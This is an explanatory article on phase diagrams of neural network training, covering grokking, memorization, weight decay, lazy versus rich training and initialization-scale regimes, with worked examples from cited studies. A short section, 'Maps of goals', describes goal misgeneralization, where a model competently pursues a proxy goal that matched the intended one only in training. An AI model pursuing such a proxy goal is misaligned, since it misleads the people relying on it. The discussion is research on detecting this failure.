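# Phase diagrams of neural network training: from hyperparameters to kinds of learned solution

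## What does a phase diagram of training show?

In a phase diagram of neural network training, each axis is a setting that an experimenter fixes before training, and each point is labeled with the kind of solution a network learns with those settings. Physicists draw such diagrams for materials, with temperature and pressure as axes and solid, liquid and gas as labels. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the form because the same network, trained on the same examples, can memorize them, find the general rule behind them, or learn nothing useful, depending on settings that seem like technical details.

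### One task, two values of one setting

Addition modulo 53 is a small example. The numbers run from 0 to 52 and wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 10 = 7, and there are 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible sums. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 30% of the sums and kept back the rest. When a setting called weight decay was 1, the networks never learned to answer the sums they had not seen. When it was 5 and everything else was unchanged, they did. The successful networks had learned to represent each number as an angle and add by rotating around a circle, while the others had only stored their training examples.

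A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The experimenter picks a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Each training step makes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss, and the learning rate scales that change. Weight decay also shrinks every weight at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. A weight keeps its size only if the changes that lower the loss offset this shrinkage. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight decay coefficient of 1 shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step and a coefficient of 5 shrinks them by 0.5%.

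Learning rate, weight decay and width (the number of units in a layer) are hyperparameters, meaning settings that the experimenter fixes and the network does not learn. The share of all possible examples used for training, called the data fraction, can also serve as an axis. The random seed instead sets the random elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the result depends on chance.

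Two scores describe the result. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the training examples, and validation accuracy (some papers write "test accuracy") is the share on examples kept back. A network that has only memorized its training examples has high training accuracy and low validation accuracy. Sometimes validation accuracy catches up long after training accuracy has risen, and researchers call this delay "grokking". On addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, the networks of Nanda and colleagues had memorized their training sums after about 1,400 steps but began to answer the held-out sums correctly only around step 10,000.

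Nanda and colleagues speculate that the smaller task needs stronger weight decay because a lookup table for so few sums needs only small weights, so mild decay does not favor the general method over it. Their other runs fit this guess. On sums modulo 113, with weight decay still at 1, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the sums had not generalized after 40,000 steps, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized at once. The effect of one setting therefore depends on the value of another, which is the reason to draw a map with two axes instead of listing good values one setting at a time.

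Weight decay alone does not determine whether a network groks. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or another form of regularization. A boundary found with one architecture and training algorithm should therefore be taken to apply only to that combination until someone tests others.

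### The original: water

At any given temperature and pressure, water left to itself settles into ice, liquid or vapor. Temperature and pressure are the control parameters, the quantities an experimenter can adjust. Each region of the phase diagram is a phase. The lines between regions are boundaries, where two phases can coexist, as ice and water do in a glass at 0 °C. To tell which phase a sample is in, physicists measure an order parameter, such as density for liquid and vapor.

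Boiling is a first-order transition. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops abruptly by a factor of more than a thousand. Near a first-order boundary, either phase can persist under conditions where the other is stable. Very clean water can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze suddenly when an ice crystal touches it, so whether a container at that temperature holds liquid or ice depends on its history and on chance. Other transitions are continuous. The magnetization of a piece of iron shrinks smoothly to zero as the iron approaches 770 °C, and the iron cannot stay magnetized above that temperature.

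These terms have counterparts in a recent map of training. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 copies of a small network on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, with one copy for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays.

| Physics term | Meaning in training | In the map of Pracher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | A quantity the experimenter varies | Learning rate and weight decay |
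| Phase | A region of settings in which training ends in the same kind of solution | Memorization, grokking, forgetting, no fitting |
| Order parameter | A measured quantity whose value tells which phase a trained network is in | Training and validation accuracy, with a cut-off at 90% |
| First-order transition | A jump between two solutions that can both persist near the boundary | Unknown: one run per point, all from the same starting weights |

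Four points on the diagram show different training outcomes. At a learning rate of 0.87 and a weight decay of about 0.00003, the network had memorized its 368 training sums by the end of the run. At 2.4 and 0.0001, it generalized, passing 90% accuracy on the held-out sums at step 8,300. At 1.4 and 0.001, its accuracy on the training sums reached 95% but fell to 20% by the end of the run. At 29 and 0.0002, it never fitted the training sums.

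### Where the analogy is loose

Perfectly sharp transitions exist only in the limit of infinite size. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, describe the same limit for spin glasses, which are magnets whose parts interact with randomly mixed signs. The free energy of a finite spin glass depends on the particular sample, and it settles on a common value only as the size grows. A glass of water holds some 10²⁵ molecules, but the network behind the map above has fewer than 18,000 weights, so its boundary should be a blurred band where the outcome can depend on the random seed. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, reran ten combinations of settings with five seeds each. The time to generalization varied most, by 18%, for a combination near the boundary, where chance could also determine whether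 the network generalized at all within the 150,000 steps allowed.

Training is also not at equilibrium. A phase diagram of water shows the state water reaches if given enough time, whereas a diagram of training shows the state networks had reached when training stopped. Pracher and colleagues propose a theory in which the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, at least while weight decay is weak. Part of their memorization region therefore consists of networks whose training stopped before they generalized, and longer training would move the region's boundary. Other boundaries in their diagram are more like physical phase boundaries, because the theory predicts that above a certain weight decay the general solution never grows strong enough, however long training lasts.

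The researcher also chooses the order parameter, which is usually accuracy. A network's answer counts as correct only once the right option outscores its strongest rival, so, as Pracher and colleagues point out, steady growth of the right method inside the network can produce a sudden rise in accuracy if many answers flip at about the same time. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between methods, so the number of different solutions a researcher finds depends on what they measure. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53 with the stronger decay all answered more than 99.95% of the held-out sums correctly, yet each used its own set of three or four rotation frequencies.

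The last difference is the number of axes. Two are enough for pure water, but training has many more, so a flat map must either hold the others fixed or pool them. Kataria varied width, data fraction, learning rate and weight decay, then mapped only the last two, shading each cell by the share of runs that generalized. The share was under 60% at a weight decay of 0.1 and close to 100% at 1.0 and above. These shares are hard to interpret as probabilities because each cell mixes networks that saw 30% of the data with networks that saw 97%, and the amount of data had a large effect in this sweep. Doubling it cut the time to generalization about fourfold, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of about 1.2.

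### Three things called a phase

The literature uses "phase" in three senses, sometimes within a single paper. In a phase diagram, it means a region of settings, as in the table above.

In the second sense, a phase is a stretch of time within one run, for which "stage" is a clearer word. Nanda and colleagues divide their main run into three stages. Memorization lasts until step 1,400. During circuit formation, which lasts until step 9,400, the rotation method takes shape while validation accuracy stays low. During cleanup, which lasts until step 14,000, weight decay removes the memorized answers and validation accuracy rises sharply. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise splits a run into one memorization phase and two generalization phases. Using "phase" in both senses is confusing because a network can pass through a memorization stage at settings well inside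 the generalizing phase, as every grokking network does. A sudden improvement during one run is also not evidence of a sharp boundary between settings, because the settings stay fixed during the run.

The third sense comes from Bayesian statistics. An idealized Bayesian learner does not follow a path through the possible weights. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights at once and revises those probabilities as examples arrive. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied such a learner on a network that must squeeze six features into two dimensions and recover them. Its good solutions look like regular polygons in the plane. To a first approximation, the learner favors the region of weights with the lowest value of

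n × loss + LLC × log n

where n is the number of examples. LLC stands for local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, taken from how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights around it shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069; the hexagon is more complex, at 8.5, and more accurate, at 0.048. With few examples the complexity term can tip the balance to the pentagon. Since n grows faster than its logarithm, the hexagon must win eventually, and at some critical n most of the probability jumps from one region to the other.

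Chen and colleagues found jumps of this kind between polygons, and also saw ordinary training move in sudden steps from simple, inaccurate polygons to complex, accurate ones. They conjecture that a Bayesian jump underlies each such step. Even if they are right, this links only the third sense to the second. The Bayesian counterpart of a phase diagram would be a jump as a hyperparameter changes, and they mention such jumps in a footnote but set them aside.

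### From spin glasses to grokking

Physicists were studying learning this way long before grokking was named. In the 1980s they realized that the mathematics of spin glasses also applied to optimization problems, with the quantity to be minimized treated as energy. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby applied this approach to networks that learn a rule in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). They treated training as a random process with a temperature. The process almost always ends in networks with few training errors when the temperature is low, but can end in networks with more errors when it is high. They then asked how the error on new examples falls as the number of training examples grows.

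In smooth networks, whose weights and responses vary continuously, the error eventually declines gradually, as an inverse power of the number of examples. In networks without that smoothness, generalization can jump from poor to perfect when the network is learning a rule it can represent exactly. This jump is a true discontinuity in the physicists' sense, and Seung and colleagues could derive it because their theory assumes equilibrium and a network of unlimited size, both of which real training lacks. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault's doctoral thesis from the academic year 2024/2025, still compares the regimes of a network to the states of matter.

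Interest among machine-learning researchers grew after Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their most striking run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay, although weight decay improved generalization more than anything else they tried. Anyone with a single graphics processor could reproduce this abrupt change, on a task with a known right answer. Later the same year, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) published maps with four phases in *Towards Understanding Grokking* and called their work a step toward a "statistical physics of deep learning". By 2026 this vocabulary was established, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking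 Transformers* (2026) describes recent work as converging on the view that grokking is a quantitative phase transition.

### Maps of goals

Liu and colleagues hoped that such physics would make models more predictable, citing the safety of advanced AI as one reason. Memorization is a poor test of that hope because it can be detected with a few held-out examples. Goal misgeneralization is harder to detect. It occurs when a model in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

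Suppose someone new to an office finds the canteen each day by following a colleague in a red coat. This works for a month, until the colleague leaves early and the newcomer follows the coat to the railway station. The newcomer was still good at following, but "follow the red coat" was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training. Both goals led to the canteen during the first month, so nobody could have told from the newcomer's behavior that month which one they had learned.

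This changes what the labels on a phase diagram have to mean. Networks in two regions of the map could pursue different goals and still have the same training accuracy, and the same validation accuracy if the held-out examples resemble the training ones. The order parameter would have to be measured in situations where the goals conflict. A natural axis would be how often training includes such a situation, which in the colleague example is the number of days in the month the colleague skips lunch. It is an open question whether such a map has a boundary between the intended goal and the proxy, and whether anyone could locate it before training the system that matters.

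## How is a map of memorizing and generalizing networks made?

To make such a map, researchers choose a grid of settings, train a network once at each point, and use a rule to label each run from its accuracy curves. Liu and colleagues published the best-known example in 2022. Their network is so simple that ten points on a line show most of what it has learned. Later papers use their names for the four phases.

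### A network with two ways to fit its data

The task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with no wrapping around. Liu and colleagues count 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one example, which leaves 55 sums. They train on 45 and hold out 10. The network has two parts. One is a list of trainable positions, called embeddings, with a position E_a for each number a. In the mapped networks each position is a single coordinate, so the ten numbers sit on a line. The other part is a decoder, a small network that receives only the total of two positions and must produce the answer:

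answer to a + b = Dec(E_a + E_b)

In the regression version, each possible answer has its own random vector as a target, and the decoder must reproduce that vector. The vectors for 7 and 8 are no more alike than those for 7 and 15, so the targets give no information about the order of the numbers. In the classification version, the decoder scores every possible answer, and the one with the highest score is the prediction.

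If the ten positions are random, the 45 training sums have 45 different totals, and the decoder can fit them by learning a separate value for each. The decoder has never received the total of a held-out sum, so its output for that sum is a guess. If the positions are evenly spaced, all sums with the same answer have the same total. The 55 sums then share only 19 totals, and a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also answers 5 + 9 correctly. Liu and colleagues built the addition of positions into the network, so it does not have to learn to add. Whether it generalizes therefore depends on where training puts the numbers.

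### Sorting the runs

The two parts train together but have separate settings. In the main maps, the embeddings have a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. The horizontal axis is the decoder's learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.01. The vertical axis is the decoder's weight decay, from 0 to 10 for regression and 0 to 20 for classification. For each run, Liu and colleagues note when training accuracy and validation accuracy pass 90%, and sort the run by these rules:

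| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

Three invented runs show how the rules work. In all of them, training accuracy passes 90% at step 700.

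- In run A, validation accuracy passes 90% at step 1,500. The gap is 800 steps, so this is comprehension.
- In run B, validation accuracy passes 90% at step 24,000. The gap is 23,300 steps, so this is grokking.
- In run C, the network has eight of the ten held-out sums right at step 100,000 and is still improving. This is memorization, even if the network would have learned the other two soon afterwards.

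Because of the time limit, the famous run in which Power and colleagues' network took close to a million steps to generalize would count as memorization here.

### Why the phases lie where they do

Training can reduce the error by moving the positions into order or by adjusting the decoder to fit whatever positions it receives. A fast decoder fits the 45 totals before the positions have moved far, and the small error that remains barely moves them further. Liu and colleagues call this a competition between representation learning and decoder overfitting.

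They tested the idea with a separate map whose axes are the two learning rates. Slow embeddings with a fast decoder led to memorization. Fast embeddings with an extremely slow decoder generalized, but late, because the decoder took so long to train. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

In the maps with weight decay as an axis, a fast-learning decoder ends up in memorization when its weight decay is weak and in confusion when it is strong. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 10, each step removes a tenth of every decoder weight, and the decoder cannot fit even the training sums. Grokking lies between memorization and comprehension. Liu and colleagues found this arrangement for addition as regression, addition as classification, and a task that combines permutations of three objects. They conclude that grokking seems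 to be a symptom of badly tuned settings. Other settings also shift the phases. At low decoder learning rates, small batches (few examples per training step) produced grokking where large batches produced comprehension, and starting the positions closer together favored comprehension.

The effect of weight decay is easier to see on a task where memorization is visible in the weights. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) gave small networks strings of thirty 1s and 0s and asked whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s, so the other 27 digits were irrelevant. The networks that memorized had large weights on all thirty digits, while those that generalized had almost no weight on the last 27. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight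 decay, the networks only memorized. With more, they memorized first and generalized later, and with more still, they learned the general rule directly. With too much, they learned nothing. In Liu and colleagues' terms, these four outcomes are memorization, grokking, comprehension and confusion.

Pearce and colleagues also saw the loss on the training examples rise slightly just before a network generalized, because weight decay was shrinking the weights on the distracting digits. The last of those weights disappeared as accuracy on new strings jumped, although most weights had been changing smoothly all along.

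### Parallelograms and the critical amount of data

If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the four positions form a parallelogram, which is flat when they lie on one line. Each parallelogram lets the network reuse an answer, because the decoder receives the same input for both pairs. Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index, or RQI, as the share of possible parallelograms that a network has formed. For the numbers 0 to 3, the three possible parallelograms pair 0 + 2 with 1 + 1, 0 + 3 with 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 with 2 + 2. A network that has formed only one has an RQI of 1/3. Evenly spaced positions give an RQI of 1, and random positions almost always give 0.

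Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy from the positions alone by counting a held-out sum as correct if it formed a parallelogram with a training sum. The prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy for networks with one coordinate per number.

Parallelograms form because the training data require them. Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly and its decoder never gives the same output for two different totals. Any two training sums with the same answer must then have the same total. Each such match is an equation about the positions, and the equations can be combined. With the numbers 0 to 5:

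- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, so E_3 − E_0 = E_4 − E_1.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, so E_4 − E_1 = E_5 − E_2.
- Together these give E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3, even if the network has seen neither 0 + 5 nor 2 + 3.
- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, which puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2.
- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 have the same answer, which puts 3 halfway between 2 and 4. Only an evenly spaced line now satisfies every equation.

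Seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to fix this layout. (Liu and colleagues count eight, because 2 + 4 appears twice in their list.)

The numbers 0 to 9 have ten unknown positions on the line. Shifting or stretching the whole line never breaks an equation, so two degrees of freedom always remain, and the training set must contain eight independent equations to determine the rest. The chance that a random training set does so rises steeply at a critical data fraction of about 40%, or 22 of the 55 sums.

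The choice of training examples also matters, not just their number. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) stopped a transformer from grokking by changing only which sums they held out, while keeping the training set the same size.

### The effective theory

Counting equations tells us where the positions should end up but not how long they take to get there. For the timing, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss, a simpler substitute that depends only on the positions:

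effective loss = average of (E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n)² ÷ sum of all E_k²

The average covers every two training sums, i + j and m + n, that have the same answer.

They motivate this formula with the simplest possible decoder, a linear one, which turns a total r into A × r + b. If the target is y, gradient descent changes r at a rate of −η × A × (A × r + b − y), where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. Take a second total r′ with the same target and subtract its rate of change. The terms b and y cancel, which leaves

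rate of change of (r − r′) = −η × A² × (r − r′)

The two totals approach each other as if connected by a spring, and the average in the effective loss is proportional to the total energy of all such springs. Without the division, the positions could all shrink to zero, which would relax every spring. Liu and colleagues prove that the division keeps the sum of the squared positions constant. The argument relies on the assumption that the decoder barely changes while the positions move, so the springs' stiffness stays the same.

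Since the force of each spring is proportional to its length, any departure from the final layout is a mixture of patterns that each fade exponentially at their own rate. Two of the rates are zero, for shifting and stretching. The next smallest, λ_3, determines how long the network takes to generalize, because the slowest pattern shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in

1 ÷ (λ_3 × η) steps

If η is 0.001, this is 2,500 steps when λ_3 is 0.4 and 20,000 steps when λ_3 is 0.05. On average, λ_3 falls as the training set shrinks, so grokking takes longer. Below the critical data fraction, λ_3 is usually zero, and the evenly spaced line never forms.

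Trained networks behaved broadly as the theory predicts. They reached an RQI above 0.95 within 10,000 steps only when the data fraction was above about 0.4, and their positions lined up after roughly three times the number of steps in the formula. The theory matches the timing of individual runs only qualitatively. Networks with a larger λ_3 generalized sooner, but the measured times differ from the predicted ones, and the plot comparing them uses half the time given by the formula in the text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the times differ because the real loss, unlike the effective loss, also depends on the decoder.

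Leaving out the decoder is a more serious limitation, because the decoder's learning rate and weight decay are the axes of the main maps. The effective theory contains neither, so it cannot be used to predict where the boundaries between phases should run. It does make a shortage of data an unlikely explanation for the memorization region, because the mapped addition networks trained on 45 of 55 sums, or 82%, far above the critical fraction. The training sums almost certainly determined the right layout, but fast decoders fitted the sums without that layout.

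RQI is also less reliable outside the simplest network. With many coordinates per number, a network can have an RQI near zero and still generalize if its decoder uses only one, well-ordered coordinate. On the permutation task, networks did better than expected from their parallelograms, so they must have had some other way to generalize. Pearce and colleagues found the opposite case, a small network without weight decay that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing, although its embeddings still had a periodic structure.

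### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues then made the same kind of map for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on addition modulo 53. Each number had an embedding with 256 coordinates. As the network began to generalize, the embeddings formed a circle. A circle suits sums that wrap around, and it is consistent with the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues later described. The map again contained all four phases.

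Weight decay did little to help generalization in the toy network, but in the transformer a moderate amount on the decoder made generalization much faster. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the number of coordinates explains the difference, because a network with far more capacity than it needs can keep a complicated decoder indefinitely unless weight decay pushes it toward a simpler one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also sped up generalization. With enough of it, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and grokking disappeared.

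They also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but only after making the problem artificially hard by using 1,000 training images instead of 50,000 and multiplying the usual starting weights by 9. For the map, they treated the last layer as the decoder and varied its learning rate and the network's weight decay. They counted a run as generalizing once its validation accuracy passed 60%, so "comprehension" requires lower accuracy on this map than on the others.

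All four phases also appeared on MNIST, but in different places. The toy network memorized when its decoder learned fast, whereas the MNIST network memorized at low learning rates and low weight decay. The much finer map by Pracher and colleagues is similar to the MNIST map. Its boundary between memorization and grokking follows the product of learning rate and weight decay, so lowering either one can move a network back into memorization. One likely reason this differs from the toy network is that Pracher and colleagues used a single learning rate for the whole network, so lowering it slows the decoder and the embeddings together and gives the embeddings no advantage. The names of the phases can be applied to a new map more safely than their positions can.

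### Memorizing and generalizing at the same time

A network can both memorize and generalize, although the four phases present these as alternatives. Doshi, Das and colleagues showed this in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023) by training two-layer networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97, with a fraction of the training labels replaced by random ones. A network can reproduce a random label only by memorizing it, so they measured memorization by accuracy on the corrupted examples and generalization by accuracy on held-out sums.

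The maps have the data fraction and the corrupted fraction as axes, with 17 values of one and 19 of the other, and there is a separate map for each weight decay. The effect of weight decay is clear at the point where half of the 9,409 sums are in the training set and 35% of those, about 1,650, have random labels.

| Weight decay | Phase | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on held-out sums |
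|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | Full inversion | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Forgetting | Near chance by the end | Near chance by the end |

With no weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorized every exception. At a weight decay of 15, it did worse on its training set than on new sums, because it gave the true answer where the label was wrong. Doshi and colleagues call this "inversion". Liu and colleagues' rules have no category for a network like this, which passes the validation threshold but fails the training one. At a weight decay of 20, the network first reached full inversion, then lost what it had learned as its weights shrank toward zero. At other points on the maps, with very little data or very many wrong labels, networks memorized without generalizing.

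Doshi and colleagues could also tell which units in a network carried the general rule and which memorized exceptions. In this task, the weights of units that carry the rule vary periodically with the input number. They scored every unit in a coexistence network for periodicity and removed units one at a time. Removing the least periodic units first lowered accuracy on the corrupted labels, while accuracy on held-out sums stayed high. When they removed the most periodic units first, the network lost the rule and kept the memorized exceptions for longer. Networks trained with stronger weight decay had fewer memorizing units, and those at full inversion had almost none.

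Weight decay also favored the rule over the exceptions in one-layer transformers, in deeper networks and on MNIST with corrupted labels. But forgetting disappeared when Doshi and colleagues changed the loss or the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input).

A map that uses held-out accuracy as its only order parameter cannot distinguish coexistence, partial inversion and full inversion. All three score near 100% on held-out sums, and only their results on the corrupted examples separate them. The wrong labels were random, so no simpler rule could account for them. Wrong labels that followed their own rule might be much harder for weight decay to remove, and a proxy goal would be closer to that case.

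### Where is the boundary in weight decay?

The maps so far show the order of the phases but not the values at which one ends and the next begins. Kataria looked for such a value by testing 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Training became unstable (diverged) in 28 runs, and 297 of the remaining 356 generalized within 150,000 steps. Kataria counts all 297 as grokking, including some with a gap of only 100 steps, which Liu and colleagues would call comprehension.

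For the runs that generalized, Kataria fitted a formula for the number of steps they needed:

steps ∝ width^−0.27 × (data fraction)^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64

According to this formula, quadrupling the learning rate halves the time, and multiplying the weight decay by ten divides it by about 4.4. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% once it includes interactions between settings. To test the version with interactions, Kataria left out all the runs at one value of a setting and predicted their times from the other runs. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5. This is accurate enough to plan an experiment on these tasks. The exponents differ from those in the theory of Pracher and colleagues, where the time is inversely proportional to both learning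 rate and weight decay, but the two studies used different training algorithms.

Fewer than 60% of runs generalized at a weight decay of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1.0. From this, Kataria conjectures that there is a critical value near 1.0, below which memorization is stable and longer training does not help. The sweep cannot confirm this boundary because it used only four values of weight decay, each about three times the last, with a single run for most combinations. Some runs at 0.1 may also have failed only because training stopped too early, since Kataria's own formula implies that they need more than four times as many steps as runs at 1.0.

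Other networks generalize with much less weight decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, which used addition modulo 97, puts the boundary for small transformers near 0.016, with nearly every run generalizing by 0.1. It puts the boundary near 0.05 for a plain four-layer network, which is more similar to the ones Kataria trained. These values are lower than Kataria's partly because the boundary is defined differently. The values of 0.016 and 0.05 come from fitted curves and mark the middle of the transition, while Kataria's 1.0 is the point where almost every run succeeds. Kataria's boundary would be closer to 0.1 if it also marked the middle.

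The time limit explains some of the rest. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), transformers that learned several tasks at once never generalized without weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.1, they generalized after about 98,000 steps on two tasks and 152,000 on three. Under Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps, the three-task networks would have counted as failures.

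## Can the boundaries between phases be derived from theory?

Researchers found the boundaries in the previous section by trial, at weight decay values ranging from 0.016 to about 1. A theory that derived the boundaries from the training settings could explain such differences. Liu and colleagues' effective theory of embeddings does not do this, because it leaves out the settings on the axes of their main maps.

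For simpler networks, researchers have derived boundaries from the scale of the starting weights, the noise in training, and a trade-off between fit and complexity. Some of these boundaries separate different learned solutions, while others only separate settings where training works from settings where it fails.

### The scale of the starting weights

Training begins from random weights, and the experimenter chooses how large they are. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out what this choice does to a network with a single layer of m hidden units:

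output = s × (sum over all hidden units of a × ReLU(w · x))

Here x is the input, w is a unit's input weights, a is its output weight, and s is a fixed multiplier. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The starting input and output weights have standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, respectively.

That makes three settings, and each may depend on the width m. Luo and colleagues show that only two combinations of them matter, apart from the overall speed of training. They write each combination as a power of the width:

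s × σ_out × σ_in ≈ m^(−γ)

σ_out ÷ σ_in ≈ m^(−γ′)

The axes of the phase diagram are two exponents, γ and γ′. The exponent γ describes how fast a single unit's contribution to the output shrinks as the network gets wider, and γ′ describes how fast the output weights shrink relative to the input weights.

The order parameter is the relative change of the input weights, meaning the farthest they move from their starting values during training, divided by their starting size. As the width goes to infinity, this number can do one of three things. It tends to zero in the linear regime, stays finite in the critical regime, and grows without limit in the condensed regime. The critical regime is the boundary itself:

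- γ = 1 where γ′ is zero or negative
- γ = 1 + γ′ where γ′ is positive

Smaller values of γ give the linear regime and larger values give the condensed one.

A rough calculation explains the line. Each unit contributes about m^(−γ), so m units working together can produce an output of about m^(1−γ) without moving far from their starting weights. If γ is below 1, this output grows with width, and tiny weight changes are enough to fit targets of size about 1. With γ = 1/2 and 10,000 units, the output can reach about 100, so the weights need to change by only about 1%. If γ is 1.75, the same network can produce only about 0.001 near its starting weights, so some weights have to grow enormously to fit the data.

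The output weights can grow instead of the input weights. When γ′ is positive, they start out much smaller than the input weights and change faster. Once they grow to a similar size, the available output has risen to m^(1−γ+γ′). This is enough if γ′ is larger than γ − 1, so the sloping part of the boundary is the line γ′ = γ − 1.

Several standard ways of choosing starting weights have a place on the map:

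| Starting recipe | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1/√m, both standard deviations 1 ("neural tangent kernel" scaling) | 1/2 | 0 | Linear |
| LeCun or He initialization | 1/2 | 1/2 | Linear |
| Xavier initialization | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Multiplier 1/m, both standard deviations 1 ("mean-field" scaling) | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Multiplier m^(−1.75), both standard deviations 1 | 1.75 | 0 | Condensed |

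Luo and colleagues turned the rough calculation into theorems that hold with high probability over the random starting weights. They also checked it on networks of finite width by measuring whether the relative change grew or shrank as they added units. The measured boundary was close to the predicted one on a toy problem with four training points and on MNIST with up to 250,000 hidden units.

The regimes differ in the solution learned. On the four-point problem, with 1,000 hidden units, the network learned a rather jagged curve through the points at γ = 1/2, a smooth one at γ = 1, and straight segments at larger γ. These curves differ only between the points, so the training data could not distinguish them. In the condensed regime, most active units also ended up pointing in a few shared directions, so a very wide network behaved like a much smaller one. This clustering is an experimental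 finding. The theorem for the condensed regime covers only how far the weights move, and it assumes that training fits the data. The theory therefore predicts that the solutions will differ in kind, but not which kind will be accurate on new inputs.

### Lazy training and the delay in grokking

Researchers often call training in the linear regime "lazy". The opposite is "rich" training, or feature learning. A feature is whatever a hidden unit responds to, such as a stroke at a certain angle. A lazy network keeps the random features it started with and only learns how to combine them.

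A network with one weight shows the difference. Suppose its output is s × (w² − 1), where w starts at 1 and the target output is 1. If s is 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the sensitivity of the output to w changes by half a percent, so the output is nearly a straight-line function of w over that range. If s is 0.1, w has to reach 3.3, which more than triples the sensitivity, and the straight-line approximation fails.

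In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a grokking network starts with lazy training and moves to rich training. It first fits its training examples with the features it already has, which may be useless for new inputs. It generalizes only later, when it learns better features.

The main example is a target that depends on the square of the input along one hidden direction. With D input dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a network that finds the direction needs only about D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Between those amounts, a network can fit the training set lazily and fail on new inputs, yet still have enough data to generalize once its features improve. With much more data, the delay in generalization disappears because the lazy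 solution already generalizes. With too little data, the network fails to generalize however long it trains.

Raising the multiplier s made the network lazier and delayed generalization, and lowering it far enough removed the delay. Kumar and colleagues got the same result with MNIST and with the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The MNIST result helps explain why Liu and colleagues, in earlier experiments, had to multiply the usual starting weights by 9 to produce grokking. Large starting weights make a network lazy, and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering the multiplier while keeping the starting weights just as large.

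This is good evidence that weight size matters partly through laziness. In some of their networks the weights even grew during grokking, without weight decay, so shrinking weights cannot be the general cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialization, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that grokking is a symptom of bad tuning.

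Whether a network generalizes depends on how well its starting features suit the task, as well as on laziness. Kumar and colleagues showed this by constructing labels that suited the starting features well, moderately or badly. The network generalized at once with well-suited labels, grokked with moderately suited ones, and never generalized from the available data with badly suited ones. A derived boundary between memorizing and generalizing would have to include this match, as well as the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues say they have no sharp formula for the number of examples or the training time required.

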